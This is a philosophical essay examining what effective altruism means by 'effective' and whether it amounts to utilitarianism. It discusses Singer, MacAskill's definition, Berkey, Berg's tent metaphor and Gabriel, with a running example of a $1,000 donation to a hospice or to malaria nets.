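# What effective altruism means by "effective", and whether it reduces altruism to utilitarianism

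## Background: effective altruism, utilitarianism and the question between them

Effective altruism is the project of finding out how to do the most good with given resources and acting on the answer. The name also refers to the movement that pursues this project. Its members compare charities by cost-effectiveness, the good achieved per unit of money or time, and they give a benefit the same weight whoever receives it. Utilitarianism, which is older and more ambitious, is a theory of right and wrong. It holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing, counting everyone equally. Because the two resemble each other, many critics consider effective altruism to be utilitarianism under another name.

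Suppose a woman has $1,000 to give away. She could help pay for night nurses at the local hospice that cared for her dying father, or she could pay for malaria prevention abroad. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income, says in *An Introduction to the Power of Effective Giving* that $5 provides a net that protects a child from malaria, which still kills 600,000 people a year. Her gift would pay for about 200 nets. Hardly anyone would call either gift bad. People disagree about whether the number of nets should decide her choice, or whether her ties to her father, the town and the nurses also count as reasons.

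In a comment thread on the blog of GiveWell (2007), an organisation that researches charities for donors, a reader named Samantha granted that her $100 would help more people if it bought bed nets for ten children in Africa, but she then qualified this concession. An earlier commenter had agreed that it is good to give to causes one knows, but doubted that suffering gives people this knowledge. Most people affected by cancer, the commenter argued, give to gigantic research organisations and have no idea what happens to their money. This is a fair point about uninformed donors, but it doesn't apply to a donor who knows exactly what a hospice does with her money and still prefers to give there.

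### Whom to give to: a short history

People disagreed about whom giving should benefit long before utilitarianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024), Greek and Roman benefactors gave mainly to their city and its citizens, paying for stadiums, festivals and military campaigns. Only the wealthiest were expected to give, and those who failed to could lose their titles or go into exile. Early Christians gave instead to the least fortunate, regardless of citizenship, and expected everyone to give.

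In Judaism, justice requires people to help the poor, a norm known as tzedakah, and how much they owe depends on how well off they are and how much the recipient needs. Islam strictly requires one kind of giving, zakat, and praises gifts beyond it, sadaqa. In Hindu, Buddhist and Jain traditions, giving, or dāna, expresses renunciation of material concerns, and givers seek out worthy recipients, such as monks under a vow of poverty. The African ethic of ubuntu recommends giving on reciprocal terms. The classic utilitarian Henry Sidgwick criticised the ordinary idea of beneficence and argued for a duty not limited by geography or kinship.

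On the civic view, the hospice is the natural choice and fighting malaria abroad is barely a candidate. The Christian idea of charity weighs against limiting giving to one's own town, but it gives priority to the least fortunate person, who may not be the one for whom $1,000 would do the most good.

### Singer's argument of 1972

The modern debate starts from an essay that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people in East Bengal destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. Britain's share of that was £14.75 million; it had already sunk more than £275 million into developing the Concorde airliner. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that no one could justify the way people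 in rich countries responded to such facts. The *Study Guide* to the essay in an online textbook on utilitarianism identifies four premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. It is bad when people suffer and die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. People in rich countries can prevent some of this by giving.
3. They can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
4. Whoever can prevent something bad without such a sacrifice morally ought to do it.

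It follows that they ought to give, and that failing to give is wrong. Singer supports the fourth premise with a famous case. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant and the death of a child is very bad.

The principle applies regardless of distance. Singer concedes that people may judge a neighbour's needs better than a stranger's, which would be a reason to help the neighbour first, but he thinks fast communication and expert relief workers have largely removed this advantage. The principle also applies regardless of how many others could help. Singer argues that people can't limit their giving to £5 on the grounds that the refugees would have enough if everyone gave that much, because not everyone will. Similarly, a bystander at the pond is just as obliged to act when other people are standing around doing nothing.

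The strong version of the principle, which is premise 4 as it stands, requires people to give until another gift would cause them or their dependents as much suffering as it relieved. That would leave them close to the material condition of a Bengali refugee. The moderate version requires them to prevent something very bad only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer believes the strong version. He offers the moderate one to show that even a premise he considers undeniable would transform ordinary life, since buying new clothes to look well dressed while others starve would already be wrong. Most people regard famine relief as supererogatory, meaning good to do but not wrong to omit. Singer considers it a duty, and when critics object that this asks too much, he answers that our ordinary standards may be at fault.

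Singer is a utilitarian, but his argument does not depend on utilitarianism. He defines "comparable moral importance" so that a person may refuse to help when helping would mean "doing something that is wrong in itself", a category utilitarians do not recognise. His principle requires people only to prevent what is bad, not to promote what is good. He supports his argument by quoting Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a man has in superabundance belongs by natural right to the poor.

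The argument also helps the woman with $1,000 less than it first appears, because Singer compares giving with spending on oneself, and she has already decided to give. The moderate principle does not require her to choose the nets, because giving up the care of dying neighbours is a morally significant sacrifice. The strong principle does, but only if that care is of less than comparable importance to what the nets would prevent, which is the point in dispute. Singer comes closest to comparing one gift with another in discussing population growth, where he says that donors should support population control instead of food relief if it turns out to be the best way to prevent famine.

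### From the essay to a movement

The effective altruism movement came to focus on comparing one donation with another. GiveWell's *Our Story* says that eight friends in the finance industry asked where they should donate, but found that charities published little about whether their work succeeded and that private foundations refused to share what they knew. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and made GiveWell a full-time project.

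Effective altruism's other origin is in Oxford. The philosopher Toby Ord, inspired by Singer and other ethicists, decided in 2009 to give away a large portion of his income, and then launched Giving What We Can with his wife, Bernadette Young, and the philosopher William MacAskill. It started that November with 23 members and had more than 4,000 ten years later (Giving What We Can, 2019). By 2026, 11,207 people had promised at least a tenth of their income, according to Giving What We Can's *We’re a global community giving part of our income*. Global health and wellbeing received 48 per cent of pledge donations in 2025, with smaller shares going to animal welfare and to reducing the risk of global catastrophes.

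The name "effective altruism" came later than the organisations. MacAskill (2019) recounts in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that seventeen people chose it democratically in December 2011, while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. They did not adopt an official definition at the time. MacAskill later proposed one that tentatively measures the good by wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally.

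### The parts of utilitarianism

Utilitarianism combines several claims, so saying that effective altruism "is" utilitarianism wrongly treats the theory as a single block. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a person can accept some and reject others. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a textbook chapter that the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell co-wrote, identifies four elements that all utilitarian theories share. Seven parts of the theory matter most for questions about giving.

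| Part | What it claims | A view that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | The rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcome is | Some acts, such as lying, are wrong in themselves |
| Welfarism | Wellbeing is the only thing that makes outcomes good | Knowledge, beauty or equality has value of its own |
| Adding up | The value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it | No number of mild headaches outweighs one death |
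| Impartiality | A benefit has the same weight whoever receives it | Family and friends may, or must, come first |
| Maximising | Only the best available act is right | An act that does enough good is right |
| No side constraints | No right stands in the way of doing the most good | Nobody may kill one innocent person to save five |
| No limit on sacrifice | The agent must do the best act whatever it costs her | Beyond some point, giving is optional |

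The last two parts follow from judging acts only by their outcomes, valuing those outcomes impartially and accepting only the best. They have their own rows because so many objections to utilitarianism are directed at them. In the Transplant case, a doctor could secretly kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Five lives are worth more than one, so classic utilitarianism seems to require the killing. Some utilitarians accept this conclusion, arguing that our intuitions evolved for normal situations and this one is very abnormal, but most amend the theory instead.

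The standard example used to argue against unlimited sacrifice bears more directly on giving. A man with dirty but serviceable shoes can buy a new pair for $100 or give the money to a charity that will use it to save a life. Utilitarianism seems to imply that buying the shoes is wrong, but most people do not believe that. Singer's strong principle has the same implication as utilitarianism in this case, but it need not in the transplant case, since it allows people to refuse to do what is wrong in itself.

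A utilitarian can drop the requirement to maximise and keep the rest of the theory. Chappell and his co-authors imagine Sophie, who can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 people at a still greater sacrifice. A strict maximiser calls the first two options equally "wrong", which misses nearly everything important about them. Leading utilitarians now tend to prefer a scalar version, which treats acts as better or worse by degrees and draws no sharp line between right and wrong.

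People accept adding up in everyday life more than its critics sometimes allow. For example, very low speed limits would save lives, but most people reject them because they would inconvenience a great many drivers. Impartiality also has a looser sense than the strict one in the table. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They do not weigh all benefits equally, but they are still impartial in the looser sense, because the extra weight goes to the worst off whoever they are.

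### Partiality, and reasons that can lose

Partiality means giving extra weight to people because of their relation to the giver. Someone can be partial in some respects and towards some groups but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the example of a professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee. She can be impartial among the candidates and among her children, and still put her own children before everyone else's. Likewise, the woman with $1,000 is partial to her town even if she does not mind which of her neighbours gets the hospice bed.

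Partialists believe that some partiality is morally admirable and does not rest on an impartial principle. Impartialists either deny that partiality is ever admirable or derive it from something impartial. They may argue, for instance, that an impartial judge would choose a rule telling all parents to look after their own children. Much depends on an inference Sidgwick made. He held that no one's good matters more than another's from the point of view of the universe, and concluded that a rational being must aim at the good generally. The philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts the first claim but questions the second, because each of us also has our own life to live. The woman can therefore agree that a child at risk of malaria matters as much as her father did, and still ask what she should do with her $1,000.

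Even a partialist has to say whom or what to favour. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics considers donors who favour the charity for whatever disease struck someone they love. The post accepts that special concern for a fiancé may justify putting the fiancé first, but argues that it seems bizarre to care much whether cancer, malaria or traffic caused the same amount of harm. It adds that a gift to a malaria charity can also express concern for the loved one. This seems right about diseases, but it has less force against giving to the hospice, where the donor may feel grateful to the particular people who sat with her father.

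These considerations can count without being decisive. A pro tanto reason favours an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend at a café and, on the way, sees a child in a burning building. If breaking the promise is the only drawback of a rescue, she must save the child. The promise is still a reason to go to the café, but the reason to save the child outweighs it. If someone had forced the promise out of her, it might have been no reason at all.

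MacAskill relies on this idea when he writes that most plausible moral views allow a pro tanto reason to promote the good. If he is right, the woman has some reason to buy the nets whether or not she is a utilitarian, and she may also have reasons of gratitude or membership to support the hospice. Two questions remain. The first is whether calling a gift "effective" when it does the most good, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally, commits the giver to utilitarianism or only to some of its parts. The second is how strong a reason she has to give where the gift does the most good if she rejects utilitarianism and has reasons of need, closeness or community to give elsewhere.

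## The definition: the most good, impartially measured, with given resources

Moral philosophers usually try to discover general truths about morality. MacAskill thinks they can also work like engineers, designing new concepts that would improve the world if people adopted them. He regards defining "effective altruism" as a task of this kind, so he judges a definition by two tests. It should fit the practice of people in the movement and the way its leaders understand the term. It should also have as much public value as possible, which means that people with many different moral views can endorse or use it, but that it is definite enough to help them do more good than they otherwise would.

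A critic can't refute MacAskill's definition by showing that people ordinarily use "effective" more loosely, because he is proposing a meaning for a phrase that a group of people invented. But she can still judge the concept by the public value he hoped it would have. It has less of that value if donors hear "effective" as a neutral word and don't notice what the definition builds into it.

The earlier definitions all involved maximising something, but some referred to "doing good" and others to "helping" or "benefiting" others, and only some mentioned evidence. Only Singer's, from 2015, made a moral claim, which was that we should do the most good we can. MacAskill led the writing of a definition for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Most of the movement's leaders endorsed that definition, and he then wrote a more exact one for philosophers.

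### Two projects, and no duty to join them

The exact definition has two parts. The first is an intellectual project, or research field, in which people use evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources. MacAskill tentatively understands "the most good" in "impartial welfarist terms". The second is a practical project, or social movement, in which people use those findings to try to improve the world. For example, someone at GiveWell who compares malaria nets with deworming pills is working on the intellectual project, and a donor who gives on the basis of that comparison is taking part in the practical one.

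In their encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism*, MacAskill and the philosopher Theron Pummer (2020) leave open whether a researcher who has no intention of doing good is engaged in effective altruism, and whether a donor who blindly follows recommendations is. But they hold that a person who genuinely tries to do the most good is engaged in the project even if she doesn't succeed. She also doesn't have to pursue it all the time, just as a fast runner is still a fast runner when she jogs.

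MacAskill describes his definition as non-normative, maximising, science-aligned, and tentatively impartial and welfarist. "Maximising" has a narrower sense here than in utilitarianism. It means doing the most good with the resources people have already set aside for that purpose, and it doesn't cover how much they should set aside. Whether the woman with $1,000 should double her gift is therefore not a question for effective altruism as MacAskill defines it. One odd result is that somebody who gives $50 a year after careful research is taking part in the project, while somebody who gives half her salary to the first charity she sees advertised is not, even if her gifts do far more good in total.

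MacAskill uses "science-aligned" to mean that people should rely on data where they can get it, and on theoretical models and rigorous argument. He does not limit evidence to randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign a treatment by chance and compare the results. No such trial could establish the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries. Experiments cannot settle ethical questions either, and MacAskill and Pummer include questions such as how to weigh the wellbeing of future people in the research.

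Apart from impartial welfarism, the most contested feature of the definition is that it is non-normative, meaning that it makes no claim about what anyone ought to do. MacAskill considered two kinds of duty that it might have included. The first was a duty to sacrifice, such as a requirement to use at least 10 per cent of one's time or money in whatever way does the most good. The second was a conditional duty, under which anyone trying to do good with some resources ought to choose whatever does the most good, within side constraints. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent opposed including a duty to sacrifice and 12.5 per cent favoured it, while 70 per cent wanted a non-normative definition and 20 per cent a normative one.

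Opinion among ordinary members is harder to judge, because the results have depended a good deal on which answers the surveys offered. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 people in the movement, 56.5 per cent thought of effective altruism as a duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent as an opportunity. Two years earlier, when respondents could also answer "both", 42 per cent did so and only 21 per cent chose obligation.

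MacAskill's main argument for leaving duties out is that more people can then join in. He also reports that Giving What We Can tried presenting its 10 per cent pledge both as an obligation and as an opportunity, and found the opportunity framing much more persuasive. He raises a further difficulty for the conditional duty with the example of someone who has already spent most of her resources altruistically and now wants to give a little to less effective charities that are dear to her. Any verdict on whether she may do so would be highly controversial. He could have avoided this by claiming only that everyone has *some* reason to do as much good as possible, but he considers that claim too weak to be interesting.

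The philosopher Brian Berkey wants duties back in. Berkey (2020), in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, identifies four commitments that a person must accept to count as an effective altruist:

- Other people's needs and interests give us strong reasons to act.
- Everyone's needs and interests matter equally, wherever they live.
- We should base our efforts to improve the world on the best available evidence.
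- Those who are well off have some obligation to contribute, whether or not they want to.

Berkey points out that effective altruists regularly criticise people who spend heavily on luxuries or give to wealthy universities and local opera houses. If the movement involves no obligations, he sees no basis within it for criticising someone who truly prefers opera. He also finds it puzzling that anyone could join a social movement while believing that its values are optional, as hardly anyone in the civil rights movement can have believed. He denies that a multi-millionaire who gives away 0.1 per cent of her income, however carefully, could plausibly call herself an effective altruist.

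Berkey directs most of this at other philosophers and notes only briefly that his view is inconsistent with MacAskill's. MacAskill could reply that effective altruists may base their criticisms on their wider moral beliefs. Singer, for example, may object to the opera donation because he believes in strong duties to the poor, a belief other effective altruists need not share. This reply answers the charge of incoherence but leaves a problem of fit.

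Effective altruists regularly criticize ordinary giving in public, so a definition that leaves out this criticism fits their practice less well. But the leaders in the survey clearly preferred to leave duties out. MacAskill judges a definition by how well it fits both the movement's practice and its leaders' understanding, and here the two support different definitions.

### Swapping wellbeing between people

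MacAskill turns the informal idea of promoting everyone's wellbeing equally into an exact condition. Two worlds with the same finite set of individuals are equally good if the individuals in one can be paired one-to-one with those in the other so that both members of every pair have the same level of wellbeing.

With two people, this means that swapping their levels of wellbeing does not change the value of the outcome. If V(*x*, *y*) is the value of an outcome in which Ruth has wellbeing *x* and Luis has wellbeing *y*, the condition requires V(*x*, *y*) = V(*y*, *x*). Suppose Ruth is the donor's compatriot and Luis lives abroad. The table shows how three outcomes score under four simple formulas, each of which is only one version of the view it illustrates.

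| View | Formula | A: Ruth 25, Luis 1 | B: Ruth 1, Luis 25 | C: Ruth 16, Luis 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Add the two levels | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| Prioritarian | Add their square roots | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Egalitarian | Add the levels, then subtract half the gap | 14 | 14 | 21.5 |
| Partial to compatriots | Count Ruth's level twice, then add Luis's | 51 | 27 | 41 |

Outcomes A and B differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. The utilitarian, prioritarian and egalitarian formulas give them equal scores, so all three satisfy the condition. The formula that favours compatriots does not, because it scores A much higher than B. But the three impartial formulas rank C differently. The utilitarian one ranks it slightly below A because it contains less total wellbeing, while the other two rank it above A because Luis is much better off. MacAskill's condition therefore leaves open a question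 on which utilitarians disagree with many of their critics.

The same condition excludes views on which something other than wellbeing makes outcomes good. If two worlds differ only in that one contains a rainforest that affects nobody's wellbeing, each individual is equally well off in both, so the worlds are equally good. MacAskill therefore excludes from effective altruism the view that biodiversity or art has value for its own sake. He also thinks effective altruists are unlikely to prioritize righting an injustice when they believe something else would do more good, even if the injustice would remain. The condition also gives no weight to what people deserve. Even if Ruth has tortured Luis, swapping their levels of wellbeing would leave the outcome just as good.

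Because the condition compares only worlds with the same individuals, it doesn't settle whether adding happy people makes a world better. It doesn't even imply that more wellbeing is better than less, since a misanthrope who ranked outcomes by how *little* wellbeing they contained would also satisfy it. The idea that more is better comes from the informal notion of *promoting* wellbeing. MacAskill and Pummer add that numbers matter, at least when other things are equal, so that restoring the sight of twenty people does more good than restoring the sight of two others. But they don't require simply adding up wellbeing. If preventing a headache is worth 0.01 units of wellbeing and preventing a death is worth 1,000, then by simple addition, sparing 200,001 people a headache (2,000.01 units) does more good than preventing two deaths (2,000 units). Many people reject that result, and they can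 do so while accepting the definition.

As stated, MacAskill's formal condition excludes some of the views he means to include about how to weigh the wellbeing of different creatures. If the condition covers both a woman and a hen, swapping their levels of wellbeing must leave the outcome equally good, so the hen's wellbeing can't be given less weight. He could avoid this by restricting the condition to humans, or by holding that views about "weight" are really views about how much wellbeing a hen can have.

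For the woman with $1,000, the most important limit is that the condition concerns only how good outcomes are. Like Nagel, she can accept it and still believe that *she* has more reason to help her neighbour. The definition doesn't contradict her, because it contains no claim about what she ought to do. Berkey's definition does contradict her if she also believes she has at least as much reason to give everything to her fellow citizens when giving abroad would clearly do much more good. On his account, she would then not be an effective altruist.

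### What "tentatively" commits anyone to

In the 2015 survey of leaders, 52.5 per cent wanted impartial welfarism in the definition and 25 per cent did not, the least agreement on anything MacAskill reports from the survey. He defends including it as a compromise. If any view of the good counted, a white supremacist could practise effective altruism. Specifying a single view, such as that the good is the sum of pleasure minus pain, would misdescribe a movement whose members disagree about what is good. Allowing all "reasonable" views would require an account of what is reasonable, and would hide how strongly the movement focuses on wellbeing.

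The word "tentatively" makes welfarism a working assumption. MacAskill describes the ultimate aim as doing as much good as possible, whatever the good turns out to be. He thinks that in the world as it is now, the best ways of promoting wellbeing are broadly the best ways of promoting the good. If people in the movement became convinced otherwise, he would replace "benefiting others" with "doing good" in the definition.

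A person can therefore adopt the assumption without believing that only wellbeing matters. A conservationist might value forests for their own sake and still agree that, at present, nets do more good than anything else her money could buy. MacAskill and Pummer add that she could pursue effective altruism and protect forests as a separate project. Welfarism can also cover freedom, virtue or beauty, provided that they are good *for* someone, according to the blog post *Welfarist, Maximizing Consequentialism (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*.

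A conservationist who thinks that saving a species matters more than saving a hundred lives will still consider the assumption false today, and her disagreement won't change the definition unless people in the movement come to share it. MacAskill also explains what would lead him to give up welfarism, but not what would lead him to give up impartiality. Calling the assumption tentative therefore gives very little reassurance to someone who rejects utilitarianism because she values closeness or community.

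The movement's website has since adopted something like his fallback wording. An earlier introduction, *What is effective altruism?*, described a project to find "the best ways to help others", while the current one, *Effective altruism in depth*, refers to "the best ways to do good". The change is probably one of style, not doctrine, since the causes in the current introduction, from pandemics to factory farming, all concern the wellbeing of people or animals.

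### Adding side constraints

MacAskill and Pummer changed the definition in 2020 to meet the objection that always trying to do the most good might involve harming people, stealing, lying or neglecting friends and family, all of which we may be obliged not to do. They first reply that people can pursue effective altruism in only some parts of life. But they concede that this is not wholly satisfactory, because someone who pursued the project all the time might still violate those obligations. They therefore define the project as trying to do the most good "without violating constraints". MacAskill had mentioned the same limit in 2019 when discussing which means effective altruists may use, but had not put it in the definition.

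The change rules out killing one patient to save five, but its effect on giving is less clear, because MacAskill and Pummer include obligations to put friends and family ahead of strangers among their examples. If the woman *owes* something to the nurses who cared for her father, that debt might count as a constraint, and she could pay it before trying to do the most good with the rest. If she merely has a reason to thank them, the constraint doesn't apply and the project directs her $1,000 to the nets. MacAskill and Pummer, who call their definition provisional, leave the question of which obligations count to moral theory. That makes the definition acceptable to more people, but two donors who accept it could disagree about nearly every gift to someone they know.

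### Four principles, and a change of list

The Centre for Effective Altruism now explains the idea mainly through principles. Zach Robinson, then its new chief executive, listed four of them in August 2024, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* presents the same four as provisional:

- **Scope sensitivity:** benefiting more lives takes priority over benefiting a few.
- **Impartiality:** with the resources they choose to devote to altruism, people try to help those who need it most, without giving more weight to those who are similar or near to them.
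- **Scout mindset:** people try to find out what is true instead of defending their own ideas.
- **Recognition of tradeoffs:** time and money are limited, so people have to choose between ways of improving the world.

Most of MacAskill's definition reappears here in plainer language. Scope sensitivity and tradeoffs cover much of what "maximising" meant, and the scout mindset resembles "science-aligned". The phrase about resources that people *choose* to devote to altruism again avoids implying a duty to sacrifice. However, welfarism is not listed separately, and the swap condition is replaced by a principle that mentions need, which may conflict with benefiting the most lives. The Centre also has a longer list of principles that it is less confident about, including "consequentialism", by which it means that people should be principally, but not exclusively, concerned with outcomes when they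 help others.

The principles have changed more than once. In 2017 the Centre listed commitment to others, scientific mindset, openness, integrity and collaborative spirit. 80,000 Hours' *Four values at the heart of effective altruism* (2022) recalls that a new introduction for the movement's website in 2022 summed up the approach in four values: prioritisation, impartial altruism, open truthseeking and a collaborative spirit. After Robinson's post, the Centre replaced these with its own four without announcing the change. Readers who noticed objected that the 2017 principles had gone through some consultation and that other organisations had endorsed them. A staff member explained that the Centre had wanted its pages to be consistent and had dropped the passage on collaboration by mistake. The Centre then restored the idea in a paragraph below the list.

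The substance changed little, since impartiality was on both of the later lists. But the episode shows that the movement is not strongly attached to any official wording, and its current pages differ on how much a member must accept. *Effective altruism in depth* includes impartiality among the principles that define effective altruism, but says they "are not absolutes, and they could change". *Frequent questions & honest objections*, on the same website, says effective altruism requires only two ethical views, that helping others matters and that doing more good is better than doing less, all else being equal. A donor who counts her compatriots' wellbeing double could accept both, although she fails MacAskill's swap test. The same page also says people can apply the approach to a cause they already care about. On that basis, the woman could practise effective altruism by giving her $1,000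 to the hospice that does the most for dying people in her town. By MacAskill's definition this would not be effective altruism, though it would not necessarily be wrong.

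## Effective at what: one standard for all, or each giver's own values

In ordinary speech, something is effective if it achieves its aim, whether or not that aim is good. In this sense, the woman with $1,000 gives effectively if she wants dying people in her town to have a nurse at night and picks the hospice that provides the most night nursing for her money. Effective altruists have usually meant something narrower, because they specify the aim as well as judging the means.

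In *Effective Altruism: How Big Should the Tent Be?*, the philosopher Amy Berg (2018) calls giving "overall-effective" if it is effective at promoting the impartial good, and "value-effective" if it is effective at promoting whatever the giver values. That might be art, political power or community, even if the giver knows that promoting it adds very little to the impartial good. Berg calls a movement that accepts only overall-effective giving a little tent, and one that also accepts value-effective giving a big tent. She argues that effective altruism has to remain a little tent to stay a distinct movement.

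### Five donors

Berg's argument rests on five cases about reproductive health care. Anne values reproductive rights because of her own experience as a woman, and she wants everyone to have them. After some research, she gives to charities that provide care to very poor women in developing countries. The Life You Can Save, a group Singer founded, recommended two charities of roughly this kind when Berg was writing. GiveWell and Giving What We Can had none among their top charities, so by their estimates Anne could have done more good elsewhere. Even if her charities had been the best of all, she would not have chosen them for that reason.

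Beatriz wants to secure reproductive rights for Americans. She gives to groups that provide care in the United States and oppose new legal restrictions. Few of the women she helps are very poor by world standards, so her money does much less for the impartial good than Anne's. Chuck lives in a wealthy community where reproductive care is good for most women and adequate for the rest. His little sister works for an organisation trying to improve it. He values both this care and the projects of people he loves, so he gives to her organisation.

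Most readers will approve of Anne's gift and many will accept Beatriz's, but Berg argues that if Anne's gift is effective because it serves a value she holds, so is Chuck's. His value is narrower than hers, but he also came to it through his own life and attachments. Someone might object that Chuck gives too little weight to people in greater need, since his money could have paid to treat a parasitic disease abroad. The same objection applies to Beatriz, who leaves out women outside the United States, and even to Anne, since reproductive care may not be what the very poorest need first. Anyone who makes this objection is again judging gifts by the impartial good.

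A big-tent movement would still exclude some donors. Dahlia wants the people around her to suffer and funds groups that prevent access to care, so she may be effective, but she is not an altruist. Evelyn hears an upsetting news story, finds a reproductive-rights flyer in her mail and writes a cheque without looking into the organisation. Reproductive rights are not her first priority, and she doesn't know whether the cheque will do much for them.

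Berg shows that one reason for admitting Anne also admits Chuck, but other reasons could separate them. For example, a movement could accept any gift that serves the giver's values and does at least half as much good as the best gift available. Anne might well pass this test, and Chuck would fail. In a note, Berg discusses the similar idea that a donor who has pledged 10 per cent of her income might instead give 20 per cent to a charity that is half as effective. She replies that this would not broaden the movement much, because many of the charities people choose for their own reasons do far less than half as much good. That may be true of the charities, but it does not show that a reason for admitting Anne must also admit Chuck.

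### Why Berg rejects the big tent

Berg argues that if effective altruists endorsed every giver's values, they would end up promoting whatever giving people already favoured, as long as the means suited the ends. The Centre for Effective Altruism once criticised David Geffen's gifts to the Lincoln Center and the Museum of Modern Art because the money could have done much more good elsewhere. A big-tent movement would have to praise these gifts if they reflected his values, and research effective arts organisations in New York for donors like him. It could offer Chuck quizzes or counselling to help him decide how much his sister's project matters to him. Its only doctrine would be one that hardly anyone denies, that when two charities serve exactly the same value, people should give to the more effective one.

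The more narrowly donors describe what they value, the less an adviser can tell them. If the woman with $1,000 values care for dying people in her town, she can compare hospices. But if she values thanking the nurses who sat with her father, only one hospice qualifies, so it is automatically the best choice.

Berg gives several reasons why effective altruists want one standard for everybody. It lets them question each other's aims as well as their methods. It may also protect them from bias, since people attached to a cause tend to overestimate what it achieves. And it gives them a reason to keep giving. If Congress fully funded reproductive care for all Americans, Beatriz might stop giving, whereas a donor committed to the impartial good would move on to the next problem. Berg does not claim that these reasons are decisive, and she notes that critics might answer that what effective altruists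 call biases help people discover their own values.

Berg's argument is more convincing about what makes the movement distinctive than about whether a big-tent version would be useful. People can accept a truism and still not act on it, as Evelyn's cheque shows. GiveWell's founders found that charities published little about their results, and donors to the arts or hospices may face the same difficulty. Berg says a service for such donors might be worse than useless if it cost more to run than it was worth, but she doesn't estimate its cost or its value. The movement's own FAQ page already goes some way towards a big-tent version.

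### Disagreement about the impartial good

GiveWell recommends charities that help people, while Animal Charity Evaluators recommends charities that help animals. They can't both be right about where money does the most good. Berg thinks they share an aim and disagree only about the calculation, which is extremely difficult. But if the evidence showed that animal charities clearly relieved more suffering, and some donors still refused to switch, those donors would have a different idea of what the impartial good is.

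A "medium tent" would include both groups. Berg finds the idea in a post by Michelle Hutchinson, one of the seventeen people who chose the movement's name. Hutchinson wrote that plausible ethical systems differ on whether to value, for example, animals or lives that have not yet begun. Berg objects with the example of Francis, who believes people have moral obligations only to humans. During a famine, the charity that best relieves human suffering hands out factory-farmed meat. Francis gives to it, and more animals suffer as a result. To someone who counts animal suffering, his gift may be worse than Anne's. Berg concludes that the medium tent raises the same problem as the big one, which is deciding whom to include. It would also gain few members, because it still excludes anyone who gives for the sake of her own projects.

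This is less persuasive than her argument about Chuck. Francis is trying to promote the impartial good, so an argument that animals matter could show him that he had chosen badly by his own standard. Chuck could accept every such argument and still give to his sister's organisation. MacAskill's definition already amounts to a medium tent, since he means it to cover several views of the impartial good. Berg's little tent requires a particular understanding of the impartial good, but she never says exactly which. If she meant the utilitarian one, the little tent would exclude people already in the movement.

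Berg thinks the little tent has room for some people who are not utilitarians, or even consequentialists. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, and Berg reads his duty of beneficence as a duty to maximise the impartial good, so a follower of Ross could be an effective altruist. But many other nonconsequentialists, such as Barbara Herman, believe that people may fulfil the duty of beneficence in ways that express their own values, commitments and projects, and Berg says the little tent has no room for them. She therefore thinks Judith Lichtenberg is wrong, but not very wrong, to claim that effective altruism simply is consequentialism. Berg leaves open whether the excluded philosophers have the better view of beneficence.

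### Fitting advice to the donor's values

In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017), Iason Gabriel proposes that advisers let donors choose the values they consider morally relevant, "within certain parameters", and then recommend whatever serves those values best. He imagines a donor who can fund one of two projects. The first divides the money equally between two villages that have no contact with each other. The second spends it all on one village and produces slightly more wellbeing overall. Suppose the first project raises wellbeing by 50 units in each village, and the second raises it by 104 units in one village and not at all in the other. A utilitarian prefers the second project because its total gain is 104 units rather than 100. An egalitarian who subtracts half the difference between the villages' gains from the total prefers the first, which scores 100 while the second scores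 52.

Gabriel suggests using equality only to break ties, but acknowledges that this would change nothing here, because the second project produces more wellbeing. More ambitiously, he suggests that the adviser give the two donors different recommendations. For donors who give special weight to rights, she would leave out projects that benefit some people by seriously harming others. She could also look for projects that do well on every list. Nick Beckstead, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, suggested to Gabriel that malaria nets were one such project, since they help some of the world's poorest people at low cost and violate nobody's rights.

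Gabriel argues that effective altruists should advise people in this way because consequentialism may be false, and because they otherwise risk driving away donors who care about fairness. He also cites the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people in free societies will always arrive at reasonable but incompatible views. *Effective altruism: an elucidation and a defence* (Halstead, Schubert and colleagues, 2017) replies that effective altruism is already ethically much broader than Gabriel suggests.

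Berg reads Gabriel as proposing an effective altruism open to people with many different values. His general wording supports this reading, but his examples don't, because equality, extra help for the worst off, and rights are all values an impartial person can hold. None of them gives Chuck a reason to favour his sister. How wide a range of values Gabriel would accept depends on the parameters, which he leaves vague.

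He does need some limits, because otherwise, as MacAskill objects, white supremacists could count as effective altruists. Berg thinks even a big-tent movement could reject "nefarious" values, meaning giving intended to cause harm, suffering or pain. That rules out Dahlia, but less clearly a white supremacist who pays for scholarships that only white students can hold and who wants nobody to suffer. To exclude him, the movement could refuse any value that treats some people as mattering less than others. Chuck would pass this test, because he can believe everyone matters equally and still think he has a special reason to support his sister.

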